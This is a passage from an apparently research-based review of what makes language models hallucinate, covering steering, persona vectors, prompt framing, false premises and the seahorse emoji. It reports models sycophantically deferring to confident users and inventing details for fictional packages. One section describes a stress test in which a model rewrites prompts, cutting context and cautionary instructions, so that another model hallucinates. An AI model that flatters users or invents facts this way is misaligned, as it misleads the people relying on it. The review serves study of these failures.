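Abstaining prevents a false answer but doesn't recover the right one, so the researchers tried to recover it by steering the models. They averaged the activations at the last answer token separately for correct and false answers, then added the difference to the 48 attention heads that best distinguished the two groups. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones.

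The researchers take this gap as evidence that they classified the models' knowledge correctly, since steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. But an answer a model gives under most prompts might also return after any disturbance, as probably happened when Akarlar patched activations between runs. A fair test would compare the steering's effect with that of random vectors of the same size.

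Steering by other methods has done worse. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters along directions that probes had found, at six different strengths, and didn't correct any errors. It changed only one layer at one position and didn't separate known answers from unknown ones, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Neither result suggests that steering is a reliable remedy. When a model lacks a fact, it should abstain or look it up in a source. For a known fact, rewording the question may help, though confident errors are the most likely to persist.

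### A state set before the first word

A prompt affects a model's answer through the activations it produces. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) examined the traces that rules and evidence in a prompt left in the residual stream of three models. These traces shifted the logits towards the matching output more than comparable changes did. Inserting a trace also restored the associated behaviour, while control insertions rarely did.

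Persona vectors are an attempt to read such a state. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to hallucinate. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the method to the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. For each trait, another language model wrote five pairs of instructions. One in each pair told Llama to show the trait, and the other told it to do the opposite. Llama answered 40 questions under each instruction, which gave 400 responses per trait.

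A third model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't match their instructions. They averaged the activations over each remaining response and then over each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

To score a new set of instructions, they took the activations $a$ at its last token, before the model had written anything, and measured how far they pointed along the vector:

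$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Karny and colleagues tested the scores on 25 new sets of instructions per trait, which asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the lowest of the eight traits. They suggest that hallucination is harder to produce on request than a tone of voice, and that safety training may also have interfered.

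This test compares the score with what the instructions asked for, not with what the model then wrote, so it doesn't show that the score predicts hallucinations. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) provides more direct evidence with a different method. It used only features active in the prompt to predict how much a small Gemma model would hallucinate in its summaries.

Steering along a persona vector has a clearer effect. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits and added them to the residual stream at increasing strengths. In Qwen3-8B, hallucinating was one of the five traits that increased most. The hallucination vector also worked in gpt-oss-20b, though hallucinating wasn't among that model's top five. But the researchers ran no controls with random vectors, and a language model judged how strongly each response showed the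 trait. They also added the vector at every step of the response, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state at the end of the prompt.

A more basic weakness is that the positive examples come from a model that was told to make things up, whereas Llama had been told to be accurate when it named the Arctic fox. The vector may therefore represent a tendency to write fiction, which may not be what causes ordinary errors.

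How researchers elicit a trait affects the vector they find. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narratives. The cosine similarity between vectors from different methods was below 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

Researchers can avoid this weakness by using real errors. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) builds its hallucination direction from right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, much as Simhi and colleagues did for steering. Such a direction may partly reflect how hard the questions were, but the model wasn't told to invent anything. For misleading prompts, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly compares activations at the last token of the same question with and without a user's wrong suggestion.

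### Instructions to be brief

Developers often tell chatbots to answer briefly, which saves money and suits many users. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on 17 models with 876 prompts based mainly on satirical news. About half the prompts asked for a brief answer. A model failed if it presented the satirical claim as fact. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to 20%.

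Many of these questions contain a false assumption, and a reply of a few words leaves little room to point it out. So the result may not apply to plain questions such as the one about Greenland.

Short answers can even be more reliable when the model is given the facts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared one-sentence, neutral and detailed answers to 50 questions about supplied texts. On the 22 questions from SQuAD, longer answers were clearly less faithful to the text (correlation −0.56). The correlations for the other two sets of questions were in the same direction but weaker, and could have been due to chance.

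An instruction's effect also varies by model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brevity shortened large models' responses by 60% and small models' by 15%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined whether instructions make models abandon an answer when a user questions it. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking for brevity made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the extra words in the prompt. An instruction fixing the format of the first answer made Llama abandon its answer 13.7 percentage points more often, but made Qwen3-4B do so 5 points less often.

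### Confident users and assigned roles

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether a user's confidence affects how well models reject false or controversial claims. They presented such claims in 580 prompts, some tentative ("Could it be true that...") and others confident ("I firmly believe that..."). The confident prompts made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. Some of these prompts also cited a clever teacher or scientist friends, so the effect isn't due only to tone.

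The models that were sensitive to tone were often not the ones that were sensitive to brevity.

| | Significantly worse with a confident user | No significant effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse when brief | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
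| No significant effect of brevity | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 (original), Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models did worse when asked to be brief, but none was significantly affected by a confident user. A single general weakness for misleading prompts would not produce this pattern. These models are now old, but newer models were not consistently better at avoiding hallucination in a later round that included reasoning models (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*).

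In a later experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) also found that sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty a user expressed. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the researchers tested 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and turning statements into questions reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%. The experiment measured agreement with the user, so it doesn't show how many known facts the models got wrong.

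One possible cause is the models' training data. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers in a popular training dataset. A model may therefore have learned to associate such phrases with people asking for help rather than people who know the answer.

Politeness seems to matter much less. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o got 80.8% of answers right when asked very politely and 84.8% when asked very rudely, a gap equal to two of the 50 base questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) used 570 questions and found almost no difference between a very polite tone (88.5%) and a flattering one (88.6%), though these tones are more alike than politeness and rudeness.

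Giving the model an expert role can also make it lose known answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the shortest version lowered it least. Longer roles improved some open-ended work, such as writing. The paper suggests that a role may make the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

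When a changed prompt makes a model lose a known answer, the model sometimes withholds information instead of saying something false. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the user to factual questions and examined 2,000 cases in which this changed whether the answer was correct. In 229 of them, the model withheld information because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. For example, it was likely to refuse even an unrelated question from a user described as a skilled safecracker.

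## Requests that presuppose something false

Most of the prompts that made models get known answers wrong contained nothing false. But a request can also assume something false, such as that a nonexistent software package is real. If the model accepts the assumption, it makes up details to fit, so part of the falsehood comes from the prompt.

### Impossible coding requests

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for an algorithm that breaks a known mathematical limit, and others named a package that nobody had published. A response counted as a hallucination if it relied on something that doesn't exist or can't be true, even if it came with a warning.

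By this standard, 54% of the responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest avoided the false premise in another way, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Only one of 1,547 responses to similar but feasible requests was a refusal, so the models could have refused far more often without being overcautious.

The requests fell into 24 categories, and the hallucination rate varied greatly between them. The table shows the rates for non-existent software components.

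| What the request named | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Dasu and colleagues don't explain these differences. Registry size probably isn't the reason, because npm has about twenty times as many packages as Rust's registry, yet their rates are similar. Each category had only 6 to 20 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

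Models hallucinated much less often when the request looked wrong. They did so on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name and on 42% of those that contradicted well-known limits of algorithms, machine learning or security. The hallucination rate on impossible tasks fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, but on plausible names of nonexistent packages it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can infer from general principles that a task is impossible, but it can't tell from a well-formed name whether anyone has published the package.

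One request asked how to load settings with an npm package called "dotenv-vault-lite". No such package exists, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, described another fictional package as a Microsoft product. Models choose the name themselves when they invent a package unprompted, but here the user supplied it. The name suggested what the package should do, and the models added what documentation for such a package would usually contain.

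The hallucination rate also varied with the framing of the request. It was 64% for internal documentation and 63% for modernising a service, but 44% for a casual question and 43% for a question from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a manager fell in between. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models object less when a task sounds like approved, routine work. However, each framing was tested on a different set of requests. Adjusting for the category of request didn't change the order of the framings, but the 21-point gap between documentation and the two kinds of question has a wide margin of error, from 8 to 34 points.

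### How much the prompt explains

Dasu and colleagues calculated that differences between prompts explain 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explain 15%. The prompts' share would be 100% if each prompt had fooled either all the models or none, and zero if every prompt had fooled the same number of models. Eleven prompts fooled all 17 models, ten fooled none, and the rest fooled some.

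If each hallucination counts as 1 and every other response as 0, a hallucination rate of 54% gives a total variance of 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25. The prompts' 34% share of that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points in hallucination rate across prompts. The models' share corresponds to about 19 points across models.

The 34% covers everything about a prompt, including its category, programming language, wording and framing. It also slightly overstates how much prompts differ, because with only 17 answers to each, their averages would vary somewhat even if all the prompts were equally hard. That variation alone would produce a figure of about 5%.

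The study doesn't break down the remaining 51%. Little of it can be sampling noise, because 16 of the 17 models used greedy decoding. Much of it probably comes from particular models failing on particular kinds of request. For example, gpt-oss 120B did better than the average large model on impossible tasks (26% against 32%) but worse on plausible names (80% against 61%). Grading errors account for some of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 138.

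### Invented details in medical questions

In medicine, Omar and colleagues (2025) put one invented detail in a clinical case and, in their title, call language models "highly vulnerable" to such attacks. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of this kind of test, classes the study as unlike real-world use because the false detail is a deliberate misrepresentation. That limits what we can learn from the study about how often the problem occurs in practice. But a doctor who misremembers the name of a test could accidentally give a model the same kind of prompt.

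The consequences depend on what the model adds. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 named something that doesn't exist, so any substantial elaboration on them had to be unsupported. They point out that an ordinary hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician would act on them very differently.

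A false detail in a question doesn't necessarily make the rest of the answer less accurate. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) planted misinformation in questions from high-risk fields and found no significant correlation between the presence of misinformation and the factual accuracy of long answers.

### More objects than the picture contains

Models that read images allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether the model gets the fact right without the false premise. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three such models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The researchers asked each model how many objects were in a picture and kept the pictures where it counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than there were, for example "the four waterlilies" in a picture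 of three.

When the picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false number in the request in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted the false number in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

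The researchers suggest that models follow the prompt more when they are less sure of their own count. When asked directly for the number, the models still answered correctly, but they gave the true count a lower probability once there were about five or more objects. For individual pictures, however, these probabilities correlated only moderately with accepting the false number for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), and weakly for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

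The researchers disabled one attention head at a time to find which ones were responsible. They replaced the head's output at every token position with its average over all positions, which removes the information specific to each token. They then ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed the answer from the false number to the true one, and disabled the top-ranked heads together.

| Model | Heads disabled | Gave the false number (before → after) | Gave the true number (before → after) |
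|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 43% → 1% | 46% → 78% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 57% → 3% | 38% → 71% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64% → 10% | 31% → 71% |

Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced acceptance of the false number by only 2 to 6 points. When the question contained no false number, the models counted about as well as before, and LLaVA-OneVision improved by 4 points. But in Qwen2-VL, disabling ten heads instead of three almost eliminated the benefit, perhaps because it disrupted the model in general.

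In all three models, the most influential head was in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but use the same language model, and they shared their top two heads and half of their top ten. The effect therefore seems to come mainly from the language model rather than the parts that process images.

The researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on counting, so a different task is a better test of what the heads do. They asked the models to describe an object but named the wrong colour, such as a purple banana when the one in the picture was yellow. Disabling the same heads reduced acceptance of the wrong colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Part of the improvement came from answers that mentioned no colour, which made up 10% to 16% of responses with the heads disabled.

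These heads make the models more likely to repeat false information from the prompt, but they may not copy it themselves. If they did, we might expect them to attend strongly to the false number, but they showed no clear sign of this. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attended mostly to nearby text, and the top head in Janus-Pro attended almost entirely to the image. Disabling the heads also made later parts of the models attend more to the image, so some of the effect may be indirect.

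The heads aren't necessary for all copying either. With them disabled, the models could still repeat a sentence on request in at least 96% of cases. In the colour task, Qwen2-VL even became more likely to keep the user's phrasing and correct only the colour, writing "the yellow banana".

### Models that don't use the facts they are given

A model can also rely too little on its prompt. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films and supplied up to 20 facts with each, written as short lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The model still got some of the questions wrong, even though the facts always included the answer and it used greedy decoding.

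Li and colleagues compared two measures for right and wrong answers. One was how much attention the model paid to the facts that link the question to the correct answer, compared with the rest of the input. The other was how closely the model's activations resembled the supplied facts while it was writing the answer. For each answer token, they took the activation vector $h_t$ from near the end of the model and compared it with a vector $g_i$ for each relevant fact:

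$$\text{similarity}_t = \max_i \cos(h_t, g_i)$$

They then averaged this over the answer and split the responses into four groups at the median of each measure. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group and includes results from two harder tests.

| Attention | Similarity to the facts | Films, one step | Films, two steps | Wikipedia tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | High | 10% | 36% | 84% |
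| Spread out | High | 5% | 15% | 81% |
| Spread out | Low | 22% | 18% | 88% |
| Concentrated | Low | 11% | 54% | 86% |

In all three tests, the error rate was lowest when attention was spread out and the activations stayed close to the facts. But on the tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time in every group, so these measures explain little of that failure.

On the one-step questions, wrong answers came with slightly more attention to the facts that contained the answer, so the model had not simply overlooked them. Li and colleagues conclude that it failed to integrate the facts and fell back on what it had learned in training. The experiment supports the failure to integrate better than the fallback on training, because they didn't compare the wrong answers with the model's answers when the facts were left out. They also attribute the failure to the MLPs, but the activations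 they measured include the output of attention heads.

Together, the two measures predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, Li and colleagues used the correct answer to decide which facts were relevant, so this detector can't work as described when nobody knows the answer.

Ignoring supplied facts and accepting false premises call for opposite remedies. Training a model to trust its prompt more might help it use the tables it is given, but might also make the model more likely to accept false premises.

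### Edits that provoke invention

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts to induce hallucinations, rather than planting falsehoods by hand. They started with 500 questions that came with source texts. In the main experiment, Mistral 7B both edited the prompts and answered them, while Llama 3.1 8B scored each answer from 0 to 100 for hallucination. Mistral received the score and an explanation before each new edit, for up to five rounds, and the researchers kept the prompt whose answer scored highest.

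The average score for unsupported additions rose from 25 to 82, and for errors in interpretation or reasoning from 29 to 79. Keeping only the worst answer from each run inflates these figures, since it favours answers that went wrong by chance or that the judge scored too harshly. The researchers identified six kinds of edit:

- cutting the source text or other context, as when a detailed question about an angled roof cut became a request for a general guide;
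- removing instructions to avoid unsupported claims or to admit when the source lacks the answer;
- removing phrases such as "based on the source";
- asking for details that the source doesn't contain, for example by telling the model to "elaborate on" Mississippi's secession;
- asking for an opinion or a subjective account;
- adding irrelevant material that makes the prompt longer.

In the main experiment, the editor cut context 3,595 times and removed cautionary instructions 3,043 times. It lengthened the prompt only 231 times and made each of the other three kinds of edit even less often. These counts show which edits the editor tended to make, not which work best. When the researchers asked it for 200 rewrites without any feedback, it cut context in 84% of them and removed cautionary instructions in 80%, but the hallucination score rose for only 39% of the prompts.

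Some of these edits remove the information needed for the answer, which makes invention almost unavoidable. When an expert checked 50 of the final prompts, the source still contained the answer for 43, and 35 of those asked for nothing beyond the source. But removing information can't be the whole explanation, because 89 of the 219 final prompts that passed stricter automatic checks still led to unsupported claims.

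Sometimes the resulting falsehoods were consistent across samples. After one edit, Mistral gave potatoes a cooking temperature that wasn't in the recipe, and repeated samples converged on the same invented range. The prompt and the model's weights had made that falsehood likely before sampling began, as with package names that recur in every run.

Other models often failed on different edited prompts. Lee and colleagues gave 200 of the prompts written for Mistral 7B to four more models. Each of the five models had between 107 and 114 prompts that scored at least 80, but only 20 prompts scored that high on all five. If the models had failed independently, we would expect about 11 such prompts.

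This seems to conflict with the coding study, in which nearly every model treated the same fictional packages as real. The results may differ partly because a request for "dotenv-vault-lite" gives every model the same falsehood, while a request for more detail leaves each model to produce its own. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues had already selected prompts that were hard for one model, and noisy scores would also make the models' failures look less alike.

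### Ignorance, deference or cooperation

A model that accepts a false premise may lack the information to identify it as false. It may also have the right information but defer to the user. Or it may be cooperating by treating the premise as something the user wants it to assume, as people often do. If a friend asks what 14 books cost at $3 each, we usually answer without asking for proof of the price.

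Asking a model directly about a false premise helps rule out ignorance as the reason it accepted the premise. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, an Italian chat model, on 25 facts. When a prompt presupposed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model adopted the falsehood for 18 facts. When a prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model adopted it for only one to four. The model therefore had the correct information about most of these facts but often didn't use it unless the question called for it.

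They also examined cases where the model gave the false answer although the right one was detectable in its activations. Removing the direction for the false word brought back the right answer in 11 of 25 such cases. Removing a random direction or the direction for an unrelated word never did. This shows that the right answer was available, but not why the model had accepted the falsehood, because making any wrong answer harder to produce could lead the model to give its next most likely answer.

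Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the image models' errors either, since they had counted the objects correctly when asked. In an example from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about objects missing from pictures, a model noted that there was no license plate and then answered a question about where the plate was.

Deference is harder to distinguish from cooperation. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added an unsupported statement to math problems that lacked a necessary number. Some statements were usable, such as the price at which Jones sold some items, and others were useless, such as Jones's birthplace. Four models answered 150 problems of each kind with greedy decoding. One model replied that the problem contained no financial information when given the useless statement, but when given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without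 mentioning that the price appeared only in the question.

Across the models, usable statements reduced the share of responses that pointed out the missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points. Madiraju accepts that the models may have been cooperating reasonably. Nothing in the prompts told the models to reject new information, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that listeners normally accommodate what a speaker takes for granted.

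Other results from the same study are harder to defend as cooperation. In questions about a supplied passage, models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage itself. A user's request to assume a number doesn't justify attributing that number to a source. When Madiraju changed a number in the middle of a worked solution, one model pointed out the error only 34% of the time, although it could have checked the number against the original problem.

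One test would be to tell the model to use only the supplied source. If it then rejected the false premise, we would know that it could check the premise but hadn't done so by default. Madiraju leaves this experiment to future work. The test wouldn't fully separate deference from cooperation, because a deferential model might also follow the new instruction.

Varying who states the premise, and how confidently, would better distinguish cooperation from deference. A cooperative model might accept a price the user supplies but should be more careful with one from an unreliable document. A deferential model should give in more often to a confident user, as several chatbots did with false claims. Some of the neurons linked to compliance also affect how often models answer questions that contain false premises. This is consistent with deference but doesn't rule out cooperation.

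Asking a model to check a question before answering doesn't always help. When Madiraju told a small Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 61% to 39%. Madiraju tested only one instruction on one model, so a better instruction might work.

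Even small models can avoid accepting false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions containing false premises. It invented an answer to 69% of them, 43 to 62 percentage points more than three comparable models did. It declined the other 31%, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary questions, so it could tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

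The coding requests probably involve both ignorance and deference. A model may have no way of knowing whether a plausible package exists, and larger models did only somewhat better on these names. But ignorance can't explain the 19% of hallucinations in which the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. That figure is approximate, because the judge and human graders agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. Deference is also a poor explanation when a model adds false details of its own. The user who asked about the fictional HTML package had assumed only that it existed, but MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft.

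## Meaningless inputs and an emoji that does not exist

A false premise in a prompt can contribute to a false answer, but random noise has no meaning, so any meaning found in a model's activations as it processes noise must come from the model or from the tools used to read it. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues looked for such meaning in models given scrambled text, scrambled photographs and pure noise. A more everyday case is the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. Questions about it make sense, but several chatbots have insisted that it exists.

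### Counting active concepts

Suresh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, the tool that revealed Gemma's features for known and unknown entities. An autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of fixed directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is active (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

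$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate approximations, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number of active concepts is the number of strengths above zero.

The researchers trained one autoencoder for each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on normal text. They then cut other text into chunks, shuffled the chunks and counted the active concepts. The count rose most in layer 9 of 12.

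| Text given to the model | Average active concepts in layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 68 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71 |
| Chunks of 10 words | 80 |
| Chunks of 6 words | 91 |
| Chunks of 2 words | 130 |
| Single words | 149 |

The count hardly changed in the first three layers. The researchers also shuffled small squares of photographs for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the middle layers, the count rose by only about 4%, from 966 to 1,004.

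Suresh and colleagues think that models search more widely for structure when the input has little of it, and call this "conceptual wandering". But the autoencoder could also have caused some of the increase. It learned to describe activations from normal text with few concepts, and may need more to approximate activations unlike those in its training data. Checking how accurately it reconstructs activations from shuffled text would help settle this, but the researchers report its accuracy only for normal text. Shuffling can also put a word about taxes next to one about whales, so more concepts may be active because neighbouring words are less related.

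### Sharks in the noise

Only CLIP received pure noise. The researchers generated 1.3 million images of random pixels and trained new autoencoders on the resulting activations. To find out what the autoencoders' concepts meant, they ran CLIP on 50,000 labelled photographs and picked the 16 that activated each concept most. They counted a concept as interpretable if the labels of those 16 photographs were close in meaning. Many concepts were interpretable, including one for bookshelves in layer 9 and one for sharks in layer 11, although these autoencoders had never been trained on a photograph.

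The researchers then used steering to test whether the concepts had any function in CLIP. They took 32 photographs that didn't activate a concept and added the concept's direction to the photographs' activations at a range of strengths. The concept passed only if CLIP gave all 32 photographs that concept's label. Some concepts passed, mostly in the early and middle layers.

The autoencoder can't simply have invented those concepts, because their directions change what CLIP does. But the test doesn't show that CLIP represented sharks when it processed noise. The autoencoder found directions along which the noise activations varied, and the researchers used only photographs to work out what those directions meant. The same direction could respond to sharks in photographs and to some meaningless texture in noise. The researchers report no comparison with random directions, some of which might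 also pass the test, since photographs that lie far along any direction may share the label it makes more likely.

Two sets of autoencoders with different random starting points shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, only 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. Suresh and colleagues see the dip as further evidence of wandering, but it also means that many of the concepts found in the middle layers depend on the autoencoder's random starting point.

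### Predicting unfaithful summaries

To link active concepts to hallucination, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2B to summarise 1,006 ordinary articles at temperature zero. Another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article didn't support. The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the concepts that the article activated in Gemma.

The best predictions came from layer 11 and explained 27% of the variation in scores for articles held out of training. On the simpler task of predicting whether a summary would score above or below the median, the predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Score predictions from layer 18, the deepest layer tested, were no better than chance.

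Some of the hallucination was therefore predictable before Gemma began writing. But the predictor may partly have measured the article's length, because it used each concept's highest activation anywhere in the article, and a longer article gives every concept more chances to reach a high value.

This experiment also tested which concepts were active, while the shuffling experiment measured how many. In the closest test of the count itself, the number of active concepts in layer 6 of CLIP predicted whether the model would mislabel a photograph, with an AUROC of 0.65, or 0.61 for shuffled photographs. More active concepts may go with more errors, but the link is weak.

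The researchers also switched off the ten concepts, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the predictions. Among the quarter of summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary said that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023 and was the first of its kind. The article supported neither claim, and neither appeared in the new summary.

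That is a large improvement, but the researchers had picked the worst summaries, so almost any change that made Gemma write a new summary would probably have improved the average. They don't report a comparison with switching off ten random concepts, which would show how much of the gain came from the choice of concepts.

### An emoji that chatbots remember

There has never been a seahorse emoji. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), a post on vgel.me, Theia Vogel repeatedly asked four models whether one exists and told them to answer in one word. GPT-5, its chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Yes" every time. Llama 3.3 70B also always agreed, and sampling changed only the capitalization, with "yes" in 83% of its answers and "Yes" in 17%.

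Other models answered correctly. All three models tested in one September 2025 release of SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a hobby project, scored perfectly, including Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI also did.

Models that answer yes when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists often go on to produce a wrong emoji. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 producing one wrong emoji after another. In another release of SeahorseBench, a model produced a dolphin emoji, identified it as a dolphin, and then produced it again.

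The model first wrongly treats the emoji as real, and second, writes a different emoji in its place. Vogel's examination of Llama's internals helps explain the second error.

### Reading the layers before the last

Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). To get its logits, a model multiplies the final residual stream vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

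$$z^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)}$$

Researchers usually apply the model's final normalisation step first. The tokens with the highest scores roughly show what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a truth probe, the lens needs no training, because it reuses the model's own output step.

Vogel applied the lens to Llama at the point where the emoji should appear. In some of the later layers, the top tokens included "sea", "horse" and the bytes that begin many emoji. The last layer then produced an emoji that exists.

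*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To write any token, a model has to build a vector similar to that token's row in the output matrix. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The same method works for a fish emoji because the vocabulary contains one that matches "fish" plus "emoji". No token matches "seahorse" plus "emoji", so the output step picks the most similar token.

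To see how this could happen, suppose the vector has only three numbers, for how much the next token should be horse-like, sea-dwelling and an emoji, and the model produces (1, 1, 2). The model computes each token's logit by multiplying the token's own three numbers by the corresponding numbers in this vector and adding the results.

| Token | Horse-like | Sea-dwelling | Emoji | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
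| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fish emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Car emoji | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The missing emoji would have had the highest score by a wide margin. Without it, the horse and the fish have equal scores, and a small change in the context could put either one ahead. Real models often write an emoji as several tokens, so they choose it in more than one step, but the same reasoning applies.

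It would also explain the loops. Some token always ranks highest, so the model gets no signal that the match is poor. It can process the fish as a fish and correct itself only after the fish is part of the text. If it still represents the seahorse emoji as real, its next attempt fails in the same way.

### How much of the explanation is established

The behaviour is well documented, and no row of the output matrix can correspond to an emoji that doesn't exist. The account of what happens in between is an inference. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, but not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in an earlier one, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. The words "sea" and "horse" could also appear simply because the question mentioned a seahorse.

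Stronger evidence would come from an intervention, such as removing the "horse" part of the vector in the late layers and checking whether Llama then chose fish more often. Vogel's readings also come from a single open model. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can apply the lens to GPT-5 or Claude, so the explanation of those models' loops relies on their behaving like Llama.

The lens doesn't explain why the models treat the emoji as real. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel. The models may have learned the error from human writing, since many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji. Or they may have inferred it from the many other sea animals that have an emoji. The idea was plausible enough that someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, though the proposal failed in 2018.

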